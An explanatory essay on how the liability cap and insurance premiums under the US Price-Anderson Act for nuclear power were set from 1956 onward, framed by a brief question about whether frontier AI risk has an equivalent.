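# Risk estimates behind nuclear liability caps, and whether AI has an equivalent

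## What a liability cap does and what an insurer needs to price one

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages payable for one accident. The US Congress set one for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. No commercial reactor had yet caused a loss that insurers could use in their calculations, so nobody could base the cap, or the price of the insurance beneath it, on experience. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is in a similar position. Researchers dispute the probability of a catastrophe, and there is no record of catastrophic losses to settle the question. Whether the nuclear cap is a useful precedent for AI depends a good deal on where its figures came from.

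### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The Act draws on several sources of money in sequence and caps liability at their total. Under the 1957 version, a reactor operator first bought private insurance, of which the market offered $60 million. The government then provided an indemnity (a promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on the liable company) of up to $500 million. Together these set the cap at $560 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the available money among the claimants.

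Starting in 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's layer with industry money. If damages from an accident at any reactor exceed the first layer of insurance, every owner of a large reactor now owes a retrospective premium. This layer could raise more money as the number of reactors grew, and by November 1982 it had replaced the government indemnity for large reactors.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current coverage amounts. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceeded that, the owners of 95 reactors would pay up to $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to $15.5 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would raise it to about $16.3 billion. Anything beyond that would need the approval of Congress, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. The largest set of claims so far, from the partial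 meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the private insurance layer.

In return, operators take on their suppliers' liability as well as their own. After a severe release, they also waive most of their legal defences, so a claimant has to show that the release caused the harm but not that anyone was at fault.

### Pricing, sizing and justifying

Debates about liability caps tend to conflate three questions: what to charge for cover, how high to set the cap, and why there should be a cap at all. Answering each one requires a different estimate of the risk.

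To price a policy, an insurer needs the probability of an accident that produces claims and an estimate of how much of the policy limit those claims would use up. Damage beyond the limit doesn't affect the price.

If lawmakers want the fund to be enough for, say, 99 accidents out of 100, they need to know how often damages would reach each level. But they can also base the cap on what insurers and the industry are able to pay, which requires no accident estimate. The present American cap is set this way. It is the available insurance plus a fixed sum per reactor, so it drops by about $158 million when a reactor shuts for good and leaves the scheme, although an accident at any of the others would be just as bad as before. A cap set this way can be well below the damage from an accident. The Congressional Research Service puts damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at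 more than $90 billion, and calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

Justifying a cap requires comparing outcomes with and without it. The comparison should cover how much expected damage the cap shifts from companies to victims or taxpayers, whether anyone would have built reactors without it, and whether it gets victims their money sooner or more reliably. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, Congress aimed in 1957 to guarantee funds for the public and to keep the threat of enormous claims from deterring private companies. Critics call the result an unjustified subsidy, while supporters answer that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims late or not at all. A low accident probability only partly helps the supporters, because it makes the subsidy small but also makes it harder to explain why companies need the protection.

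Ignorance of the risk can itself justify a liability cap. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, Butler's account from inside the insurance industry soon after the Act passed, says the law cut off liability because the cost of a major nuclear loss was unknown. By that reasoning, a cap can be set without a risk estimate if people agree that nobody has a good one.

### How a premium is built

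In outline:

**Premium = expected annual loss + risk load + expenses**

The expected annual loss is the average loss per year, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. Expenses cover commissions, salaries, taxes and inspections. The risk load is the insurer's charge for uncertainty and for the capital it must hold in case of a large loss.

The usual way to calculate that load for catastrophe cover is to multiply the capital the policy requires by the return the insurer wants on it (Robbin 2013, *Catastrophe Pricing*). If a policy requires $10 million of capital and the insurer wants an annual return of 8%, the load is $800,000 a year. How much capital a policy requires is contested, and Robbin compares several methods that give different prices for the same account. For a rare and very large loss, the load can be many times the expected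 loss.

This is why one can't infer an accident probability from a premium alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, for $500 million of cover. If the whole premium reflected expected losses from accidents that exhaust the policy, it would imply about one such accident per site every 450 years. But the premium also pays for smaller claims, expenses and capital, and insurers refund a large part of it ten years later if claims across the industry stay low.

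### Pricing with a loss record, and without one

Insurers prefer to estimate the expected loss from a long record of similar, independent losses. Suppose 100,000 drivers each have a 5% chance of making a claim in a year. The insurer expects 5,000 claims, and chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 140, or 3%. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, an actuarial textbook chapter, uses this law of large numbers to explain why the average is a sound starting point for a price.

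Almost none of this method works for nuclear power. If each of 95 reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, the whole fleet would have about one a century. Insurers would pay no catastrophe claims in almost every year, and they would learn little about the true rate from those years. Suppose they had a record of 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record is 90% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and still 37% if it is 1 in 1,000. Expected losses should be ten times higher at the second rate, but the record is only weak evidence for the first. In 1957 insurers had no commercial record of any length.

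It also matters whether losses are independent of one another. One hurricane damages thousands of insured houses at once, and a short record may or may not include such a storm. In *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing*, a study note on the insurance that insurers buy, Clark (1996) works through a property insurer's six-year record. Losses were between 40% and 62% of premiums in every year except 1992, when Hurricane Andrew pushed them to 152%. The actuary removes Andrew's losses, which would have added about 15 points to the average, and adds a catastrophe allowance of 10 points instead. Even with six years of data, the catastrophe part of the price comes from outside the insurer's own record.

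Reinsurers used to spread the cost of a catastrophe over an assumed payback period, so a loss they expected once in 20 years added 5% of its amount to each year's price. This is an expected-loss calculation with a guessed frequency. Most property insurers now use engineering-based models, which simulate thousands of years of events and calculate the damage to insured buildings. *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001), an actuarial policy monograph, reports that insurers had widely adopted such models for hurricane and earthquake rates.

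Scenarios are a cruder method, in which an analyst describes one severe event and adds up its cost, sometimes attaching a rough probability. Solomon, Whipple and Okrent (1978) did this for several industries in *More on Insurance and Catastrophic Events*, estimating about $20 billion for an airliner crashing into a crowded sports stadium and $25 billion for a massive reactor accident. Such figures can inform the size of a cap, but an insurer can't use them to price coverage without a probability.

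Nuclear liability insurers still rely on expert judgment. In the section of their report that draws on the insurers' own account, Arceneaux and colleagues state that "actuarial assessments are not possible" for this risk. Underwriters compare reactors by type, size, location, containment and operating history, and charge more for a large reactor near a city than for a small remote one. This ranks reactors against each other, but the general level of premiums remains a matter of judgment.

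McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* gives a numerical example of such judgment. It concerns insurance for damage to the plant itself, which posed the same difficulty. From 1959 to the end of 1971, the insurers collected about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses. The largest single loss was about $3.5 million, but many policies covered up to $100 million. A committee of five actuaries had to decide how much this good record should lower the rates.

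The committee assigned half of the money for losses to the first $5 million of any loss and half to everything above that. Past fires suggested that half was too much for the upper part, but the engineers and underwriters thought radioactive contamination made a catastrophe much more likely than in an ordinary fire, and their view prevailed. The committee then chose how much weight to give the absence of large losses, using the formula P/(P + K), where P is the premium collected over 20 years and K is a constant that they set at $500 million. With $48 million collected, the clean record got a weight of about a tenth. In McClure's sample calculation, the rate falls by 4.9%. If the committee had given the record full weight, the same calculation would have cut the rate in half. Nearly all of the difference comes from K, which the actuaries set high because they wanted to see much more premium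 collected before trusting the record.

### Splitting a loss at the cap

Call the loss from accidents in a year L and the cap C, and suppose at most one serious accident a year. The company and its insurers pay L or C, whichever is smaller. Averaged over all outcomes, weighted by their probability, their share is:

**E[min(L, C)]**

Actuaries call this the limited expected value; Bodoff (2013), in *An Actuarial Model of Excess of Policy Limits Losses*, notes that they adopted it to value losses under a policy limit. The rest stays with the victims, or with the state if it chooses to pay:

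**E[max(L - C, 0)]**

The two parts always add up to the full expected loss.

An invented example shows the proportions. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $10 billion, no chance of any other accident, and a cap of $500 million. The expected loss is $10 billion divided by 10,000, or $1 million a year. The part under the cap is $500 million divided by 10,000, or $50,000. The other $950,000 lies above it. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

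| Yearly chance | Cost of the accident | Expected annual loss | Under the $500 million cap | Above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million | $50,000 | $9.95 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million | $500,000 | $9.5 million |

If an accident would already exceed the cap C, making it ten times as costly does not change the insurer's expected loss, but making it ten times as likely multiplies that expected loss by ten. For more realistic risks with many possible loss sizes, the insurer's expected loss is the integral of P(L > x) from x = 0 to x = C, where P(L > x) is the probability that the loss exceeds x, so it does not depend on how far losses go above C. The size of losses above the cap does not affect the risk load either, because an insurer that can lose at most $500 million has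 no reason to hold capital against $100 billion.

So with a cap, an insurer doesn't need to know how large the worst-case loss could be, but the probability of a loss matters as much as ever. Estimating what the cap costs the public still requires both the probability and the worst case.

An insurer's policy limit would protect it even if the law set no cap. Arceneaux and colleagues report that nuclear insurers still value the statutory cap because, without it, every supplier to a plant would want its own policy. One accident could then trigger many policies at once, so insurers would offer less coverage on each.

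The example also overstates how much the cap takes from victims, because companies can go bankrupt. As Solomon and colleagues point out, an operator with unlimited legal liability can in practice pay only its insurance plus its assets. If the company in the example could raise $3 billion, it would bear an expected $300,000 a year without a cap. The cap lowers that to $50,000, shifting $250,000 a year onto victims or the state, who would bear the remaining $700,000 with or without the cap.

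## How insurers set and priced the first $60 million

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, reactor companies began asking insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. Nobody sold that much. Butler recalls that a $5 million limit was then "a big deal", and he guesses that the American and foreign markets together would have put up $20 million or less against any one risk. Over the next three years insurers had to decide how much cover they could offer and what to charge. They set the amount without estimating what an accident would cost, and they had very little evidence of how likely one was.

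### Adding up what insurers would risk

By March 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, had given ten executives from fire and casualty insurers security clearances to study its records and visit its plants. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the official history of early nuclear regulation, describes the preliminary report that this Insurance Study Group wrote in June. The executives thought they could cover physical damage to a reactor much as they covered boilers and machinery, although contamination needed more study. They worried most about liability to the public. They considered a catastrophe unlikely but potentially more serious than anything then known in industry. They warned that total claims could be extremely high but gave no figure.

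On 24 October 1955 they gave their first figure, telling AEC staff that insurers could probably write $25 million of liability cover for each plant. They were also working on a pool in which each company would commit a specific sum, because even several of the largest companies together couldn't provide the cover the reactor industry said it needed.

By May 1956 there were three pools. Stock companies, which belong to shareholders, had set up one for liability and another for damage to the plants. Mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, had set up a third that covered both. According to Butler, the organisers of the stock liability pool wrote to every stock company that a standard directory listed as selling miscellaneous liability insurance, and asked each to risk at least $25,000 per plant. At that minimum, the 243 original members of the two pools that sold liability cover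 would have raised only about $6 million. They actually supplied about 70% of the capacity (the most that insurers together will put at risk on one insured event), or roughly $170,000 each on average. Reinsurers supplied the rest.

Insurers offered a total of $60 million to $65 million of cover per plant. According to Mazuzan and Walker, no other American industry had ever had more than $15 million available. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) shows that the new total applied separately to liability and to property, although Mazuzan and Walker present it as the two combined. The stock pool offered $46.5 million of liability cover and the mutual pool $13.5 million, and the pools offered another $60 million for damage to the plant. One accident could therefore cost them $120 million.

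The liability commitments in 1957 added up to about $65 million, but the pools set the policy limit at $60 million. Butler explains that they held some back because people had already used the round figure of $60 million many times in congressional hearings, and because they wanted a cushion in case members left. When commitments fell to about $62 million in the early 1960s, the cushion allowed the pools to keep the limit unchanged.

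Insurers could offer four times the previous maximum coverage because the pools let each company know the most it could lose. Each company was liable only for its own share, even if another member defaulted. In March 1958 insurers also began excluding nuclear accidents from their ordinary business liability policies, so that a company in the pool wouldn't pay a second time because it also insured a reactor's pump supplier. Each nuclear policy had a single limit for its whole life, because courts had sometimes counted two accidents where insurers counted one. Legal costs came out of the same limit, since radiation injuries can take decades to appear and the lawsuits might be very expensive. Members also had to put all their reactor business through the pools. Earlier pools, which let companies pass on only the risks they didn't want, had lost money.

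So the $60 million was the total that a few hundred companies were willing to lose on one plant, not an estimate of what an accident would do to the people nearby. A higher estimate of the damage wouldn't have raised it, and might have lowered it by frightening some companies into committing less.

The figure nevertheless became the basis for deciding how much insurance a reactor needed. The Price-Anderson Act required every reactor of at least 100,000 electrical kilowatts to carry all the private insurance available. For smaller ones, the AEC had to find a rule quickly, and it published a temporary one eight days after the Act took effect. According to Butler, the AEC assigned the full $60 million to a reactor producing 400,000 kilowatts of heat, roughly equivalent to 100,000 kilowatts of electricity. That set the rate at $150 of insurance per kilowatt of heat, with a minimum of $250,000.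 Most private reactors then running were research reactors of under 1,000 kilowatts, so they needed only the minimum, which Butler compares to what many people carried on their cars. He writes that the pools might have given up then if they hadn't made a commitment to Congress about the large reactors to come.

### Pricing by comparison

In February 1957 the insurance pools sent the AEC and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy provisional estimates of the yearly premiums for five reactors. The AEC's own study of reactor accidents, WASH-740, reached the commissioners in mid-March, too late to inform these first rates.

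The underwriters did have the record of the government's reactors, which was good but short. Butler says that rating nuclear liability was largely a matter of "flying by the seat of your pants". The underwriters looked at other very valuable risks where a loss was very unlikely, such as the suspension bridges around New York and the big ocean liners, but found nothing conclusive. They also looked at charges for the upper layers of other large policies, and at what banks charged for standby loans, where a bank promises to lend money if the customer ever needs it. Banks usually charged between a quarter and a half of one percent a year for this promise, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. That is a price for keeping $60 million available, and it would have been the same for any other unlikely event.

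To set prices for individual plants, the pools described a reference reactor that didn't exist and scored each real reactor against it on five factors:

- **Type.** Insurers believed that boiling-water, pressurised-water, gas-cooled and other designs differed in hazard.
- **Use.** A reactor that operators start and stop frequently probably carries more risk than one that runs continuously. Research reactors also tended to have more people around them, such as students.
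- **Power.** Butler calls this a fair measure of how much damage a reactor could do.
- **Location.** This covered how close the reactor was to a population centre.
- **Containment.** Underwriters charged more if they thought the outer shell was missing or inadequate.

Insurers used the scores to price the first $1 million of cover, then priced the rest on a fixed scale. Each of the next four million cost half as much as the first, and the price per million kept falling until each million above $40 million cost 2.5% as much as the first. The minimum price per million was $1,000 for a power reactor and $500 for a research reactor.

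Mazuzan and Walker report yearly premiums of $130,000 for the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, and $250,000 for Commonwealth Edison's plant at Dresden, Illinois. Three research reactors got quotations of $55,000 to $64,000. Mazuzan and Walker don't state how much cover these premiums bought, but on the insurers' scale the Yankee and Dresden figures both fit the full $60 million. If the first million cost Yankee $18,000, the total comes to exactly $130,000. For Dresden, a first million at about $38,300 gives $250,000.

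| Slice of cover | Price per million, relative to the first | Dresden's price per million | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 100% | $38,300 | 1 in 26 |
| Next $4 million | 50% | $19,200 | 1 in 52 |
| Next $5 million | 20% | $7,700 | 1 in 130 |
| Next $10 million | 10% | $3,800 | 1 in 260 |
| Next $20 million | 5% | $1,900 | 1 in 520 |
| Last $20 million | 2.5%, or $1,000 if higher | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

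The rate on line is the yearly premium divided by the most the policy can pay. It was 1 in 240 for Dresden's whole policy and about 1 in 460 for Yankee's. The highest quoted premium Butler mentions is $364,000, or 1 in 165, for a large power reactor he expected to start in 1961 or later.

### What the rate on line does and doesn't reveal

Like today's premiums, Dresden's premium of 1/240 of the limit can't be read as an accident frequency, but Butler's breakdown shows how much of it was for claims. The pools assigned 10% to long-term catastrophe reserves and profit, 10% to the companies' expenses (half of it for inspections), 3% to taxes, and a further share to commissions. That left 67% to 75% for claims, with the higher share on larger premiums. At 75%, Dresden's premium provided $187,500 a year for claims, or 1/320 of the limit.

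The same money also had to cover smaller claims, and about 61% of Dresden's premium paid for the first $10 million of cover. The price of covering a catastrophe is at the other end of the table, where the $1,000 minimum applied. The pools set this minimum because they held that an underwriter should be paid for putting large assets at risk, however remote the hazard. Yankee paid the minimum on each million of its last $40 million of cover, so nearly a third of its premium would have been the same for any power reactor with an equal or lower score.

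Some experts the AEC consulted for WASH-740 put the yearly chance of a serious accident at a large reactor between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Even at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss on Dresden's last $20 million of cover would have been at most $200 a year, and the pools charged $20,000. We can't tell from the price whether the underwriters believed these estimates, because they would have charged $20,000 either way.

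The scale is also weak evidence about the size of accidents. If the prices had covered only expected losses, they would imply that a loss above $40 million was one-fortieth as likely as a loss large enough to use up the first million. The pools applied the same proportions to every power reactor, apart from the minimum. A large reactor near a city should have had more of its risk in the upper slices than a small one in a desert, but a high score for power or location raised the price of every slice by the same proportion.

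Two AEC officials, Harold Price and Don Burrows, reviewed the quotations for the Commission. They found that the cost was unquestionably higher than what utilities paid for normal liability insurance, but they accepted the explanation that insurers without statistics had to charge more than they would for a familiar risk. They were also reassured by the insurers' promise to reconsider the premiums after ten years.

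### The ten-year refund

Under this promise, which insurers called the Industry Credit Rating Plan, the pools put the claims share of each premium into special funds. After ten years, they returned any money left from a given year's premiums to the policyholders who had paid them. The pools calculated refunds across the whole industry, so a plant that had caused a claim got the same proportional refund as one that hadn't.

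The plan began as a solution to a tax problem. The pools wanted to save up for a catastrophe, but the government would normally have taxed unspent premiums as income, so the pools would have had to charge far more to build the same reserve. The tax authorities agreed not to tax the money because insurers could never keep it and would have to either pay it to claimants or return it.

Butler saw a second benefit in the refund. Some people outside the insurance business thought the prices were high, and neither side had many facts to support its view. The pools didn't have to prove their prices were right, because they would automatically return any excess premiums. But if premiums turned out to be too low, policyholders owed nothing more and the insurers had to make up the difference.

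In a decade without claims, Dresden's utility would therefore get back up to three-quarters of its $250,000 annual premium. In return for risking $60 million, the insurers would keep 10% of the premium for catastrophe reserves and profit, plus the investment income on the fund. That 10% was about $25,000 a year, or 1/2,400 of the limit.

The fund was also much too small to pay for a catastrophe. McClure puts it at $11.8 million at the end of 1967, when the liability limit had risen to $74 million. A loss that reached the limit on one policy would have emptied the fund and cost pool members and their reinsurers another $62 million.

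### How far the limit has grown

In 1965 the pools asked their members for more capacity, and from January 1966 they offered $74 million, $14 million more than before. Congress cut the government's indemnity by the same amount, so the cap stayed at $560 million. According to the *About Us* page of American Nuclear Insurers, the association that now runs the surviving pool, the insurance limit then rose to $82 million, $95 million, $110 million, $125 million and $140 million. It reached $160 million in 1979 and $200 million in 1988. Arceneaux and colleagues report that it rose to $300 million after the attacks of September 2001, $375 million in 2010 and $450 million in 2017. It has been $500 million since January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

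After adjusting for inflation, the present limit is worth less than the one insurers offered 45 years earlier. Arceneaux and colleagues value the 1979 limit of $160 million at $563 million in 2019 prices.

The limit also did not keep up with the size of the reactors. According to McClure, the pools insured seven power reactors at the end of 1966, averaging about 220 megawatts of heat output. He expected four more to start by the end of 1969, averaging at least 2,000 megawatts. If power is a fair guide to possible damage, as Butler thought, the new plants could do about nine times as much damage as the old ones. In 1969 the limit rose 11%, from $74 million to $82 million.

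In McClure's account, the limit depended on how much capacity insurers and reinsurers would commit. When the pools sought more in 1968, he was unsure they would succeed, because mergers had cancelled some companies' commitments and reinsurers around the world were cutting back. By 1998 the American members kept only 31% of the liability risk and passed the rest to reinsurers, mostly abroad, according to Bailey, Blake and colleagues (1998) in *The Price-Anderson Act – Crossing the Bridge to the Next Century*, an earlier report to Congress for the NRC. Most of the mutual companies' share disappeared at the end of 1997, when their pool stopped issuing policies, but the limit stayed at $200 million.

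### Claims, refunds and the price level

Insurers had almost nothing to pay for the first two decades. By the end of 1967, the liability pools had incurred about $112,000 in losses and legal expenses, compared with nearly $12 million set aside for them. McClure lists two sizeable claims. One followed a 1964 accident at a fuel plant in Rhode Island, where an unintended chain reaction killed a worker. The other was a disputed claim that radiation exposure had caused an employee's child to be born disabled. The rest were for minor spills, mostly in transit.

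Refunds were correspondingly high. Bailey and colleagues report that the pools returned at least 95% of the money set aside for claims from each year's premiums from 1957 to 1968. The share was 28% for 1970 premiums, which came up for refund in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. By the end of 1997, insurers had paid about $131 million on 195 alleged incidents, about half of it for Three Mile Island. Refunds on premiums from 1957 to 1987 came to $209 million, or 62% of the money set aside.

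Experience therefore affected what plants paid mainly through the refund, and affected the rates themselves much less. McClure wrote after eleven years that the pools still didn't know whether the general level of their rates was right. They had lowered prices somewhat for power reactors and raised none, even though the cost of settling ordinary injury claims had risen about 63% in a decade. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, prices rose only modestly after Three Mile Island.

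The rate on line has also stayed close to where it started:

| Policy | Yearly premium | Cover | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, 1957 quotation | $250,000 | $60 million | 1 in 240 |
| Yankee, 1957 quotation | $130,000 | $60 million | 1 in 460 |
| Average power reactor policy, 1998 | $410,000 | $200 million | 1 in 490 |
| Average site with one reactor, 2025 | about $1.1 million | $500 million | 1 in 455 |

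These figures aren't quite comparable. The 1998 average includes sites with several reactors, which get a discount, and a higher limit should by itself lower the average price per million because the upper millions are cheaper. Applying the 1998 scale to Dresden's 1957 price for the first million adjusts for the limit. On that basis, $200 million of cover costs between $380,000 and $415,000, depending on how the minimum price applies. The actual 1998 average was $410,000. After four decades of reactor operation, including one serious accident, the price of cover was roughly what the first underwriters had set.

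The method had also changed little. The 1998 scale still charged half the price of the first million for each of the second to fifth, and 2.5% of it for each million between $40 million and $60 million. Prices in between were slightly higher than before. Underwriters still used the original five factors and had added a sixth, operating history, which covered a plant's radioactive releases, regulatory record and any abnormal events. Bailey and colleagues describe how the NRC had come to use calculated accident frequencies in regulating reactors, but the factors that set a plant's premium did not include one.

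## How Congress chose $500 million

James Ramey, the staff director of the Joint Committee, suggested the other $500 million of the 1957 cap in the spring of 1956. Mazuzan and Walker report that he had no hard evidence of what a realistic figure would be. He was thinking of what could pass, and chose $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, readily agreed.

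Anderson announced the proposal about a month before he introduced it as a bill on 25 May 1956. The AEC had not yet commissioned WASH-740, which reached the commissioners in March 1957. Later accounts often get this order wrong. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) treats the study's estimate of $7 billion in property damage as the basis for the belief that companies needed a limit. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* says power companies cited the study to explain why they needed help. They may well have done so in 1957, but industry executives had been meeting about the liability problem since September 1954. The $500 million figure was almost a year old when the study appeared.

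### Whether companies would build without it

At the start of 1956 it wasn't clear that the government would offer any cover. A panel advising the Joint Committee thought it would be at least two or three years before a lack of insurance held up any substantial private project, and called a federal programme a last resort. AEC staff agreed that it was too early for one. They told the commissioners that the decision should depend on whether companies would go ahead without government cover, not on new technical information about accidents.

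The companies gave their answer in February and March. Willis Gale, the chairman of Commonwealth Edison, told the Joint Committee that he thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely but that someone had to cover it. He said everyone should share the risk through the federal government, since everyone would benefit from nuclear power. Philip Sporn, president of American Gas and Electric, said that only working reactors could provide data on accidents, but companies couldn't run reactors until they had some assurance that very large claims would be paid.

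In mid-March the committee held a closed two-day seminar with insurers, utilities, manufacturers and lawyers. The utilities and manufacturers said that nobody could calculate the realistic limits of the damage, so only complete indemnity would be enough. Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but wouldn't load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Others said they wouldn't start building. They had an obvious interest in saying this, and the committee could test their claims only by refusing them indemnity.

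At about the same time, the lawyer Arthur Murphy argued in a preliminary report for the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, that the AEC should also make sure the public got compensation. The AEC was slower to adopt this second aim. Green (1973), in *Nuclear Power*, quotes an AEC official testifying in May that the agency was trying to remove a roadblock for industry and had not approached the bill as disaster insurance for the public. The two aims call for different figures because any cap protects a company from ruin as long as someone else pays the claims up to it, while a low cap can leave the public with most of the damage.

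### Cole's formula and the AEC's unlimited promise

Two members of the Joint Committee introduced the first bills in early March. Melvin Price's bill would have had the AEC indemnify reactor owners, builders and suppliers against any liability their insurance didn't cover. Sterling Cole's bill would have limited liability to twice the plant's original capital cost ($100 million for a $50 million plant). If claims exceeded the limit, a court would have divided the money.

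One advantage of Cole's formula was that anyone could calculate the limit from a company's accounts. The limit would also have risen as plants got bigger. But a plant costs roughly the same to build in a desert as beside a city, even though an accident beside a city would do much more damage. An expensive safety feature would also have raised the limit while making an accident less likely. Some lawyers doubted that the bill was constitutional.

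By the end of April the AEC had drafted its own bill, which promised unlimited indemnity. According to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, general counsel William Mitchell explained that a catastrophe was so unlikely that nobody could calculate the probability or extent of the risk. The staff argued that any limit would therefore be arbitrary and might be too low to compensate victims fully. Unlimited indemnity would guarantee full compensation and avoid a constitutional challenge over limiting what victims could recover.

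Mitchell's argument is stronger for the probability of an accident than for its extent. When accidents are rare, analysts have too few to estimate how often they happen, but they can still assume one occurs and calculate what the radiation would do. The AEC presented estimates of this kind a few weeks later.

The staff also looked for a formula to decide how much private insurance each reactor should carry before the government would cover damage. They considered the cost of the plant, its power, the radioactive material inside it, the population nearby and several combinations of these. They concluded that the simple formulas left out important factors and the complicated ones depended on many arbitrary assumptions, so they settled on the amount insurers were willing to sell.

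They reached a similar conclusion about what to charge. A fee based on risk would require estimates of the size of the risk and the probability of an accident, and they thought both were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to make. They proposed a nominal $100 to cover paperwork. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the bill for the White House, objected that protection above the insurance layer was worth money to a company, so giving it away would be a subsidy. The Commission reluctantly added an annual charge at "reasonable" rates, to be set after looking at the insurers' premiums, which in effect meant copying the insurers' guess about the risk.

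When the hearings opened on 15 May, Harold Price of the AEC told the Joint Committee that neither $500 million nor any other particular figure had a "sound basis".

### Anderson's reasons for a limit

Anderson had run an insurance agency before he went into politics, and he thought ceilings on policies were worthwhile in themselves. He also doubted that members of Congress who worried about the budget would vote for "a blank check" covering every reactor accident, whatever the claims. He said that if the industry didn't like $500 million, it might have to be satisfied with nothing.

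This is a reason to limit what the government promises to pay, but it doesn't explain why Anderson also proposed that the companies owe nothing beyond that amount. The AEC's bill didn't need a liability cap, because the Treasury would have paid every valid claim above the insurance. Once Anderson limited the Treasury's share, unlimited liability would have left the companies to pay the rest, and they said they wouldn't build on those terms. His proposal therefore ended their liability at the point where the public money ran out. Victims would bear any damage above that unless a later Congress decided to help them.

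### The damage figures Congress had

Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, gave the committee its first official dollar estimates. He assumed the worst case he could describe, in which a reactor ran at full power for 100 days and its core then burst, releasing all its fission products (the radioactive wastes that build up in the fuel). For a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat, he put property damage at $50 million to $200 million. Such an accident might kill 20 to 50 people in an area with 200 to 500 inhabitants per square mile, and expose another 300 to 500 to possibly damaging radiation. He warned that the results depended heavily on the weather and on the height and timing of the release.

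Anderson asked whether there was any point in talking about damage of more than a billion dollars, or even $500 million. Libby replied that his figures were "pretty conservative". Anderson then asked why the AEC couldn't accept a limit, and suggested that $500 million, with the insurers' $60 million, would be relatively complete coverage. Libby saw that he had undercut his own agency's bill, and said he wasn't sure his figures were the upper limits of the possible loss.

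Anderson defended the $500 million limit by citing Libby's estimate that no accident could cost more than $200 million. This argument was weaker than it looked, because the limit would matter only if the estimate was too low. If Libby was right, the limit would not harm victims, but it would not save the Treasury any money either, because an unlimited promise would cost the same.

Anderson also knew of a much higher estimate. Green reprints an exchange from the same hearings in which Charles Haugh, speaking for an association of casualty insurers, mentioned that other estimates existed. Anderson replied that an organisation had shown him one of up to $5 billion on condition that he not reveal it, and Haugh thought he had seen the same document. Anderson called it "a composite of a hundred guesses" and regretted that nobody would put the basis for it on the record. The committee couldn't examine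 the figure, so it's hard to fault its members for giving it little weight. But it was about nine times the proposed cap, and the chairman was then citing $200 million as the AEC's figure for a complete release.

Green thinks this reluctance to give figures was general. As a lawyer at the AEC, he helped draft the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies, and he recalls at least a tacit understanding that nobody would raise liability until the law passed, for fear of alarming the public. In 1956 the bill's supporters had to show that the risk was extraordinary enough to need government money, without frightening the public into opposing reactors. Industry witnesses generally compared the possible damage with their companies' assets and avoided giving a dollar total, although Green finds it clear from their testimony that they could imagine liability well above $500 million.

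### The June correction

On 13 June the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, wrote to the committee to clarify Libby's figures. Libby had described reactors by their heat output, as engineers usually did, but power plants are normally described by the electricity they produce. Fields assumed four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity. On that basis, Libby's larger reactor was only an eighth of the size of the planned Dresden plant, which was to produce 200,000 kilowatts of electricity. The estimates for a complete release then looked like this:

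| Estimate | Heat output | Electrical output | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libby, May | 10,000 kW | 2,500 kW | $5 million to $24 million |
| Libby, May | 100,000 kW | 25,000 kW | $50 million to $200 million |
| Fields, June | 400,000 kW | 100,000 kW | $130 million to $600 million |
| Fields, June | 800,000 kW | 200,000 kW | $180 million to $900 million |

For a plant of Dresden's size, the proposed total of $560 million would have paid for all the property damage at the low end of the range and 62% of it at the high end. Consolidated Edison was planning a larger, 265,000-kilowatt plant at Indian Point. Fields gave no figure for a plant that big, but if the top of the range kept rising at the same rate, it would have reached about $1.1 billion. These sums leave out compensation for deaths and injuries, which would have had to come from the same fund.

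Smaller releases were also possible. If 1% of the fission products escaped from a plant of 100,000 electrical kilowatts, Fields put the damage at $2 million to $8 million, which the private insurance would easily have covered. To choose a cap from these figures, Congress would have needed some idea of how likely each size of release was, but neither Libby nor Fields provided one. The AEC's witnesses said only that a major accident was extremely remote.

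Senator Henry Jackson had raised this point in May, when Anderson asked why anyone needed the programme if the AEC was taking so many precautions. Jackson replied that a small chance of an accident didn't mean the damages would be small, and that someone would have to pay for them. Harold Price agreed with both senators, saying that the risk was remote but the AEC couldn't guarantee that an accident wouldn't happen.

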